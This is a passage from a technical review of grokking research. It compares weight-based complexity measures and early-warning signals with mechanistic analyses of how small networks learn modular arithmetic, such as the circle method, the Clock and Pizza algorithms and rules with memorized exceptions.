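| Effective rank | One weight matrix | None for a whole layer, but a change for a single unit | One singular value decomposition per matrix | Falls around the onset and for thousands of steps afterwards | Close to its maximum in some networks that have learned the rule |
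| Description length | Weights and training data | Can change, because all layers share one rounding step | A search over many compressed versions, with a loss check for each | Rises during memorization and falls as the network generalizes | Depends on the compressor, and stays far above the length of the rule |
| LLC | Weights and training data | None for the true value, but the estimate can change | Thousands of steps per estimate, each about as costly as a training step | Peaks after memorization and falls as test accuracy climbs | Sampler settings can change the estimate by orders of magnitude |

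With 10,000 sampler steps per estimate, tracking the LLC at 20 checkpoints of a 20,000-step training run takes 200,000 sampler steps, ten times the number of training steps. Computing the weight norm or the effective rank requires only the weights, so anyone can do it for a published model whose training data is secret.

### Signals before and after the onset

The weight norm can seem to fall before or after the onset, depending on how one dates the fall. In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 97 with eight seeds. Golwala dated the fall to the first step at which the norm was below 75% of its value at step 3,000. This step came after the onset in every seed, by 450 steps on average.

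That lag depends on the threshold. In the first seed, the norm crossed 75% at step 5,500, 200 steps after the onset. If it had fallen at a constant percentage rate since step 3,000, it would have crossed 90% at about step 3,900, well before the onset. In Golwala's single run on composing permutations of five objects, the norm crossed the 75% threshold at step 7,600 and the onset came at step 20,200, an exception to the paper's conclusion that the norm consistently lags the transition.

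*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) instead compares the norm at generalization with the norm at memorization. In all 14 runs with a clear delay, the norm was lower at generalization, with a median ratio of 0.42. This is compatible with Golwala's result, because a norm that falls throughout the transition is already lower at the onset and crosses a fixed threshold later. The norm at memorization did not predict the onset (rank correlation 0.06), but runs whose norm fell faster generalized sooner. The paper conjectures that networks generalize when the ratio reaches a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5, but about a quarter of the runs generalized at a ratio of 0.54 or more.

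Golwala's own signal rose an average of 950 steps before the onset of generalization. It divides the distance between the average activations of different classes by the spread within each class. It can give this early notice only where labelled test data exists.

A signal can also come early without detecting a rule. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, studied a synchronization score for hidden units:

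1. Average each unit's activation over all inputs that have the same answer.
2. Find the frequency at which this average varies most strongly.
3. Find the frequency that the most units share, and compute the share of units that have it.
4. Correct for chance, so that 1 means that all units agree.

The task was multiplication modulo a prime, which has simple frequencies only if one lists the answers in the right order. Every nonzero number is a power of some fixed number g, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Modulo 7 with g = 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. Sorting the answers by exponent therefore turns multiplication into addition.

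Sivasankar trained two-layer transformers with 20 seeds per modulus and took synchronization to begin when the score reached 0.5, provided it stayed there for 500 steps. The table shows how many of the runs that synchronized did so before the onset.

| Modulus | Answers sorted by exponent | Average lead in steps | Answers in ordinary order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 19 of 20 | 1,960 | 1 of 18 |
| 97 | 17 of 19 | 1,237 | 1 of 11 |
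| 113 | 13 of 20 | 405 | 0 of 18 |

Both counts use the same activations from the same networks. Someone who didn't know to reorder the answers would have concluded that the units became organized after the onset. Unlike the four complexity measures, this score works best when the user already knows what kind of circuit to expect.

Synchronization's lead over grokking is weak evidence. In this experiment and a similar one on six other tasks, all 179 networks that grokked had memorized their training data first. On average, memorization preceded the onset of grokking by more than synchronization did, so any quantity that changes while a network fits its training set would also change before grokking. The time of synchronization predicted the onset poorly, with a pooled rank correlation of 0.18.

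An earlier version of Sivasankar's paper called synchronization on modular addition a causal precursor of grokking and the earliest available predictor that the circuit was forming. Sivasankar withdrew both claims. The experiment behind the causal claim changed the weight decay after synchronization but never changed synchronization itself. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* cites the first version's average lead of about 1,700 steps on addition, which the revised paper no longer relies on.

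### When test accuracy collapses

A network can lose its general solution long after grokking while still fitting its training data perfectly. A complexity measure that works as intended should rise again when this happens. Prakash and Martin (2026) call this collapse anti-grokking in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, for which they trained two kinds of network far past generalization. They kept the training set the same, unlike Varma and colleagues in their ungrokking experiments.

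One network, with three layers, learned to recognize handwritten digits from 1,000 images without weight decay. Its test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and had fallen to about 50% after ten million. The other was a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, whose average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%. Prakash and Martin describe this as a collapse back to chance, but chance is 10% for digits and below 1% for the addition task, so both networks kept part of what they had learned. With a small amount of weight decay, accuracy on the digits declined only slightly.

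For the digits network, they compared the weight norm with three measures from Golechha's study of grokking on real-world tasks and two from WeightWatcher, a program that Martin wrote. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (Prakash and Martin, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes in more detail how the weight norm and Golechha's three measures behaved.

| Measure | How they computed it | During the collapse |
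|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Square root of the sum of squared weights | Kept rising, as it had during grokking |
| Activation sparsity | Share of unit outputs below a threshold | Kept rising, as it had before |
| Absolute weight entropy | −Σ\|w\| log\|w\| over the weights | Fell sharply, which Golechha had suggested as a sign of generalization |
| Approximate local circuit complexity | Change in the output probabilities when 10% of the weights become zero | Stayed low |
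| Tail exponent α | Steepness of the upper tail of the squared singular values | Fell from 2.9 to 1.1 |
| Correlation traps | Outlying singular values that remain after shuffling the weights | Rose from 0 to 7.5 in the first layer and 1 in the second |

Prakash and Martin find correlation traps by shuffling the entries of a weight matrix and comparing the shuffled matrix's singular values with the range that random-matrix theory predicts. Shuffling destroys every pattern in how the weights are arranged, so any singular value still outside that range must come from the sizes of the weights alone. They prove that a single sufficiently large entry produces a trap. In the first layer of the digits network, the most extreme weight reached −14.8.

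The transformer also had no traps before the collapse and an average of 4.9 per matrix afterwards. This makes the trap count the best warning in the comparison, but a trap doesn't show how much test accuracy a network has lost. With weight decay, the digits network ended with two traps in its first layer and one in its second, although its accuracy had barely dropped.

The exponent α is less reliable. According to the theory behind it, 2 is the ideal value and anything lower means overfitting. In the transformer, α was 4.1 before grokking and rose from 2.0 to 3.9 during the later collapse. Prakash and Martin interpret the rise as forgetting rather than overfitting and note that α may be unreliable in such irregular matrices. Without test data, one could not tell from a value of about 4 whether the network had lost its rule or had never learned one.

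Of the four complexity measures compared here, Prakash and Martin tested only the weight norm. Their local circuit complexity is a different quantity from the LLC. Effective rank would be easy to add, but it is unclear whether it would rise or fall. In the transformer's embedding matrix, three frequencies held 89% of the squared norm at peak accuracy and 12% after the collapse, which suggests that the matrix had spread over more directions. But Prakash and Martin report rank collapse in some layers.

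The digits result may come from unusual training settings. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) train a new, regularized final layer on the activations from a network's earlier layers and compare its accuracy with the original network's. In the small-sample digits example from *Omnigrok*, they found that the activations got worse early in training and that the final layer was poorly matched to them. They therefore consider the delayed generalization in this example an artifact. Prakash and Martin used a similar set-up for their digits experiment, with starting weights eight times their usual size. The objection doesn't apply to their modular addition result.

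Chou and colleagues found that on modular addition, permutations and parity, the activations improved gradually before the onset while the final layer was biased towards the training examples. A complexity measure computed over all the weights combines these two processes.

### Comparisons over many networks

*Fantastic Generalization Measures* (Jiang et al., 2019), the evaluation of more than 40 measures mentioned earlier, predates most of the work on grokking and compared measures on a much larger scale. It ranked all the networks together and also checked each training setting separately, since a measure can do well overall just by tracking one setting that affects generalization.

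Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) argued that even such averages hide failures and that a measure should be judged by how well it holds up across settings. Suppose a measure correctly ranks all 80 pairs of networks that differ only in depth but gets all 20 pairs that differ only in weight decay wrong. Its score, the share of correct pairs minus the share of wrong ones, is 0.6, even though it is wrong every time it compares two strengths of weight decay. A similar problem arises when comparing a table with a rule, because the comparison is usually between two particular networks rather than an average over thousands.

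Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, later examined individual failures by changing one training setting at a time in a 50-layer image classifier. These changes barely affected its test error. They focused on the path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output and doesn't change when layers are rescaled. With one optimizer, the path norm started at about 100,000 for small training sets and fell steadily as the set grew. With another optimizer at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and did not change in a consistent direction.

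The path norm also kept changing after the classifier had fitted all its training images, slowly declining with the first optimizer and rising about a hundredfold with the second. Zhang and Louis suggest that the second optimizer keeps increasing the size of the classifier's scores once every answer is right. A measure can therefore be stable under rescaling, a basic requirement for complexity measures, and still depend on the training method.

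The experiment most relevant to lookup tables replaced a growing share of the training labels with wrong ones, which forces a network to memorize more. A tenfold change in the learning rate reversed whether the path norm rose or fell as that share grew. A memorizing network trained on random labels could therefore look simpler than one that generalizes if the two were trained with different learning rates.

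A second measure, based on how far the weights are from zero, was less sensitive to training settings but gave nearly the same values for three image datasets of very different difficulty. Zhang and Louis had more success with the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training labels. It followed both the difficulty of the datasets and the share of wrong labels. However, it depends on the architecture and the training data, not on the trained weights, so it gives the same value to a lookup table and a rule that fit the same examples.

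### Requirements for a sound reading

These failures suggest some requirements for using a complexity measure as evidence of what a network has learned:

1. Train a random-label control with the same architecture, optimizer, learning rate and weight decay. Include networks that saw the true labels but never generalized. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) compares grokking runs with runs without weight decay. Such controls are useful, but a failed seed with identical settings, like the one in Mehendale and Chopra's experiment, is a cleaner comparison.

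2. Measure untrained networks too. Sivasankar's score stayed below 0.03 for 95% of random-noise samples at modulus 59, but one untrained network reached 0.39. Comparing a trained network only with noise would have credited training with structure that was already there.

3. Use several seeds and report each one. If a measure were equally likely to move in either direction, five seeds would all move in the predicted direction 1 time in 32, and eight seeds 1 time in 256. Single-seed results can't rule out this kind of luck.

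4. Train until the value settles. The audit in *At-Grok Is Not Converged* dates generalization and compression separately, marks runs that ended too early to date either, and excludes runs that never fully generalized. It also checks that the final value has levelled off, and gives no verdict on the order of events if too few runs remain. The onset needs the same care, because test accuracy can cross a threshold and fall back. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* counts a network as having grokked only after three consecutive evaluations at 98% or more.

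5. State the definition and every setting that affects the value. Golwala's weight norm is the sum of the norms of the separate weight matrices, so two matrices with norms of 3 and 4 give 7, while the usual definition gives 5. An LLC estimate needs its sampler settings beside it, and a compressed size needs its compressor and tolerance.

6. Decide before looking which way the value should move and how large a change counts. Sivasankar fixed the thresholds, seeds and training lengths before the main runs, and labelled the analyses chosen afterwards as exploratory. Without such a rule, a fall in α on one task and a rise on another can both pass as signs of the same collapse.

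## What inspecting the circuit adds

In addition modulo 113, a network that adds but never subtracts 113 is right on the 6,441 pairs (50.4%) whose sum is below 113. The mistake would not show up in a training or test set made only of such pairs.

A very simple network can do this. Let the score of each candidate answer c be

2c(a + b) − c²

which equals (a + b)² − (a + b − c)², so the candidate closest to a + b scores highest. The inputs enter only through their sum, so the network needs no hidden units and only one direction in its input matrix, while the circle method with five frequencies needs ten. Its description is short too. Only its weight norm might be high, because keeping 113 neighbouring answers apart on one line takes large weights.

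For every sum above 112, the closest candidate is 112. The network therefore answers 112 to 100 + 50, where the right answer is 37, and it fails on all 6,328 pairs that wrap around. Anyone who traced its computation could predict these failures without testing those pairs. A low effective rank does not reveal them, because a right rule and a wrong one can both have it. This example is a calculation, not an experiment, and a network trained on the pairs that don't wrap around might learn the circle method instead, since that fits them too.

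### Confirming the circle method

Mechanistic confirmation means inspecting and intervening on a network to show which computation it performs. Nanda and colleagues did this for addition modulo 113. They identified the circle method from the weights, then replaced parts of the trained network with what the method predicts. If they had misinterpreted the weights, the replacements should have hurt the network's performance.

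| Change to the network | Loss afterwards (originally 0.00000024) |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 middle-layer units with formulas that use one frequency each | 3% higher |
| Keep only ten directions of the middle layer's output, a sine and a cosine per frequency | 50% lower |
| Delete those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| Replace the network's scores with a weighted sum of five cosines | 80% lower |

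Without the ten directions, the network did worse than guessing, which gives a loss of ln 113, or 4.73. This is the strongest result in the table, because the percentages describe changes to a loss that was already close to zero. The sum of five cosines also accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores across all pairs and candidate answers.

The replacements matter more than the patterns that suggested the method, because Pearce and colleagues' small network kept a periodic pattern while it switched to memorizing.

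### Following the rule and the table separately

Once they knew the circuit, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of the network's performance came from it at any point in training. For each candidate answer, the network's scores on all pairs form a 113 × 113 grid. A Fourier transform rewrites the grid as a sum of 12,769 waves, and the circle method uses only 20 of them. The calculation then gives two losses:

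- Restricted loss is the loss when one keeps only those 20 waves and a constant. It is low if the rule works by itself.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when one deletes the key frequencies and keeps everything else. It is low if the table works by itself, because a table spreads over nearly all the waves and hardly depends on any 20.

In the main run, the two losses divided training into three periods:

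| Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400: memorization | Falls with the training loss | High | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400: the circuit forms | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000: cleanup | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

Test accuracy therefore jumped only when the network removed its memorized answers. The sum of squared weights fell through both of the later periods, smoothly at first and then sharply. Someone who plotted only that sum would have seen one long decline, and could not have told that the network was building a general rule for most of it and deleting its lookup table at the end.

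*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* repeats the measurement on 29 transformers that grokked addition modulo 97. On average, the restricted loss had fallen halfway about 1,970 steps before the grokking onset, and the excluded loss had risen halfway about 1,030 steps before it. At 3,000 steps before the onset, test accuracy averaged 16% and the excluded loss was 4.8, slightly worse than guessing (4.57). The networks therefore already needed the circuit to fit their training pairs while still failing on most other pairs.

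The two studies draw the boundary between the periods in different places. Mehendale and Chopra interpret a rising excluded loss as a sign that the network is removing its table. In Nanda and colleagues' run, that loss rose while the circuit was forming and had levelled off when cleanup began. A rising excluded loss shows that the network relies more on the rule, but it is not enough to date the removal of the table.

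Both losses also require the key frequencies, which come from the finished network. The losses can explain a training run afterwards but, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge, cannot predict when the jump will happen.

### A rule with a list of exceptions

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained a two-layer network of 500 units on half of all pairs for addition modulo 97, with random answers for 35% of the training pairs (about 1,650). Without regularization, the network fitted nearly all the corrupted examples and still answered nearly all the test pairs correctly.

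To find out where the exceptions were, they scored each unit by how periodic its weights are. The score, called the inverse participation ratio, comes from the Fourier transform ŵ of a unit's weights:

Σ|ŵ|⁴ / (Σ|ŵ|²)²

If n coefficients have equal strength and the rest are zero, the score is 1/n. A pure cosine wave has two equal coefficients, so it scores 1/2. Unstructured weights at modulus 97 score about 0.02 to 0.03. The trained network's units fell into two groups, one with high scores and one with low.

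Doshi and colleagues then removed units one at a time. When they started with the least periodic, accuracy on the corrupted examples fell, while accuracy on the test pairs and the correctly labelled training pairs stayed high. When they started with the most periodic, test accuracy fell, but the network still gave the wrong answers it had learned from the corrupted examples. These results suggest that the more periodic units carried the rule and the less periodic ones carried the exceptions.

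Strong weight decay turned nearly all the memorizing units into periodic ones, and the network then gave the true answers to the corrupted examples. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's output during training, left the memorizing units in place but gave them little influence on the answer. A complexity measure computed from the weight matrices alone would still count those units.

With still more weight decay, the network generalized at first, but then its weights shrank toward zero and it failed on both training and test questions. Its weight norm was lowest after it failed.

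### When the exceptions hide the rule

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) raised the share of wrong labels to 80%. They trained two-layer rectifier networks on half of all pairs for addition modulo 113, so about 5,100 training answers were wrong and about 1,300 were right. The networks had poor test accuracy, so anyone judging them by their answers would have called them memorizers.

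For each hidden unit, Liu and Lu found the strongest frequency in its output weights, kept only that frequency in its input and output weights, and deleted the rest. The filtered network gave the right answer for nearly every test pair. The deleted parts, run as a separate network, reproduced most of the wrong labels. So the original network had learned the rule, but its stored answers overrode it.

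Removing whole units worked much less well, even when ranked by the same periodicity score. Filtering a pruned network also recovered less than filtering the full one. Liu and Lu conclude that the rule is spread over many units that also help to store wrong answers. Doshi and colleagues got a cleaner separation, but they used fewer wrong labels and a network whose units square their input. So whether a rule and a table occupy different units seems to depend on the network and how much it has to memorize.

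The filter doesn't divide the network exactly, because rectifiers are not linear and the outputs of the two partial networks don't add up to the original output. It also works only because Liu and Lu already knew that the rule uses frequencies. For modular multiplication, where the ordinary order of the numbers hides the periodic pattern, the periodicity score was a worse guide than a simple bound on how much each unit can change the answer.

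Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, varied the weight decay for a network of 2,000 units, with 80% of the pairs in training and 10% of those labels random:

| Weight decay | Correct training answers | Random training answers | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fits | Fits | Fails |
| 0.0001 | Fits | Fits | Right on nearly all |
| 0.0005 | Fits | Ignores | Right on nearly all |
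| 0.001 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The networks in the middle two rows perform similarly on test pairs, but one of them also stores about 1,000 exceptions. A complexity measure should give that network a higher value.

Wang and colleagues also explain why networks start to fit wrong labels before right ones, an odd result that Liu and Lu had reported. With true addition, changing one number while keeping the other fixed always changes the answer, so two correct examples that share a number in the same position never share an answer. When labels are random, such examples sometimes do share an answer, and a training step that helps one then helps the other. By their count, a randomly labelled example has on average almost two such partners in a full set of pairs, while a correct one has about 0.2 when 10% of the labels are random. So the order in which a network fits its examples is a poor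 guide to which of them it has covered with a rule.

### Two algorithms with perfect accuracy

Neural networks can solve modular addition with more than one circuit. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls Nanda and colleagues' circuit the Clock, because it adds angles as a clock hand does, and describes another called the Pizza. Both place the numbers on circles, but the Pizza takes the midpoint between a and b instead of adding their angles. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line a midpoint is near, as if it were picking a slice.

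At frequency k, with modulus p, the two algorithms give candidate c these scores:

| Algorithm | Score |
|---|---|
| Clock | cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) |
| Pizza | \|cos(πk(a − b)/p)\| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) |

The extra factor is a weakness because the midpoint of two numbers on opposite sides of the circle is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. At modulus 59 and frequency 1, the numbers 0 and 29 have a factor of 0.027, so the candidates' scores are almost equal. At frequency 2 their factor is 0.999, so a network with several circles can still tell the candidates apart for such pairs.

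Zhong and colleagues confirmed the difference between the Pizza and Clock networks by deleting circles. A Pizza network was right on 32.8% of pairs with one circle left and 91.4% with three. A Clock network with three circles was right on all of them. Once a circle was isolated, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

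The algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary attention with a fixed version that treats both inputs alike. Networks with a larger share of ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, which relies on attention for multiplication. Wider networks needed a larger share before they switched to it. Some networks combined the two algorithms.

Effective rank would not distinguish a Clock from a Pizza with the same circles, because both embeddings use two directions per circle. It can also count circles that contribute little. One Pizza network had six circles in its embedding, but three of them alone gave the right answer for only 16.7% of pairs, and Zhong and colleagues found that those three did not contribute significantly to its predictions.

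Most of their networks fit neither description. Among the one-layer transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy, only 34.3% had circular embeddings, and among those with two to four layers, between 6% and 12% did. The test for a circle was strict, and many of these networks had an unusual form of attention, so these percentages may not apply to standard transformers. Some embeddings looked like a line with the numbers in a different order, so a line in the weights does not prove that a network learned the wrong rule that never wraps around. Zhong and colleagues left these algorithms for later work.

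The number of distinct algorithms depends on the level of detail used to describe them. Liu and Lu cite a 2025 paper in which McCracken and colleagues claim to have found one abstract algorithm behind modular addition in neural networks. The scores of the Clock and the Pizza differ by a single factor, so they could count as one rule at a coarse enough level, although deleting circles makes them fail on different inputs.

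### Arithmetic by many partial rules

A language model may produce its answers using neither a lookup table nor a single rule. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) describes the arithmetic of language models as a "bag of heuristics", in which many units each favour answers with some simple property. For example, one unit in layer 30 most strongly raised the scores of tokens such as "5", "05" and "005". The paper classifies this unit under two heuristics, one for answers that match a digit pattern and one for answers between 4 and 6.

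Several heuristics of this sort can jointly determine an answer. If some units raise the scores of answers between 200 and 299 and others raise the scores of answers that end in 0, ten candidates fit both, and further units can narrow the choice. Unlike a lookup table, such a collection covers many sums that were absent from the training data, but it can fail where too few heuristics apply.

After Merullo and colleagues edited an OLMo-2 model, it answered 220 instead of 260 for 20 + 80 + 160. Heuristics might explain this error, since the answer is about the right size and has the right last digit, as one would expect if the edit had removed some heuristics and left others. A single error can't establish this, because a damaged general circuit might also get one digit wrong.

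A collection of heuristics and a rule with a list of exceptions should both take more bits to describe than a rule alone and fewer than a lookup table. A single complexity score for the whole network can't distinguish them, although they fail in different ways. The network with exceptions is wrong on the listed inputs, while the heuristics can fail on any input they don't cover well enough.

### Internal signals need controls too

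Looking inside a network does not guarantee interpreting it correctly. Mehendale and Chopra tested whether Doshi and colleagues' periodicity score could warn of grokking without test data. They averaged the score over a network's units and recorded when it rose three standard deviations above its early values.

| Network | Grokking runs with a signal before the onset | Runs that never generalized but gave a signal |
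|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5, trained on random labels |
| Transformer | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |

The table uses the first 5,000 steps as the baseline. The score rose in every network, including those that only memorized, so a rise does not show that a rule is forming. In the feedforward networks, the apparent lead also depended on the baseline, because the signal nearly always came right after the baseline period ended. The median lead was 10,000 steps with a 2,500-step baseline and 2,500 steps with a 10,000-step baseline.

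Only one of 63 combinations of signal, baseline and threshold in the feedforward network gave early warning in every run with no false alarms. Its signal was the size of the gradient, and its baseline was 5,000 steps. With a baseline of 2,500 steps, the same signal gave a false alarm in all five random-label networks. Mehendale and Chopra call the finding exploratory, because a search over that many combinations can produce one success by chance.

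These results don't undermine the use of the score by Doshi and colleagues, who compared units within one network and then removed units to see what changed. Observing that an average rises over time doesn't involve such a test.

### Proofs of accuracy

Deleting parts of a network shows that an explanation is roughly right, but not how much of the behaviour it leaves out. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns the bound. A good explanation gives a bound close to the true accuracy with little computation.

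The most direct way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the network works, but the proof soon becomes too long as the number of inputs grows. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 inputs, while picking the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 has about 16.8 million. A network might solve the second task by attending to the largest number and copying it. If one can show from the weights that the largest number always gets most of the attention, the proof can treat large groups of inputs together. A lookup table should have no such shortcut, because each stored answer needs its own check.

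Gross and colleagues used their understanding of the circuit to prove performance bounds for small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. They report preliminary evidence that more understanding gives shorter proofs, and they could use the tightness of a bound to grade how faithful an explanation was.

The main obstacle to proving that a network answers correctly was what Gross and colleagues call structureless error, the part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover. A proof has to assume the worst about each unexplained part, and the worst cases add up. Suppose the right answer leads by 1.0 and four unexplained parts can each reduce that lead by up to 0.3. Together they could reduce it by 1.2, so the proof can't certify the answer, even if their effects always cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead of guaranteeing the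 worst case, which would give up some of the certainty that makes a proof attractive.

A proof also covers only the inputs its author names. A short proof could show that the network that never wraps around is 100% accurate on pairs with a sum below 113.

### The cost of inspection

Nanda and colleagues report that analyzing a one-layer transformer on a single task took "significant amounts of manual effort". Gross and colleagues' proofs cover only one-layer, attention-only transformers, and they list larger models, middle layers and layer normalization as future work. Even for these small networks, they could do little to shorten the part of the proof about what attention copies to the output.

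Automatic methods take less work, but they rely on someone having already worked out the algorithm. Zhong and colleagues can sort networks into Clocks and Pizzas without examining each one because they know how each type's scores should vary. Most of the networks they trained had no circles, and the same tests don't explain those.

Researchers have also inspected circuits mostly in small networks. In the experiments on Pythia and OLMo-2, they measured how far they could round the models' weights or which directions they could delete, but did not trace the computation the weights perform.
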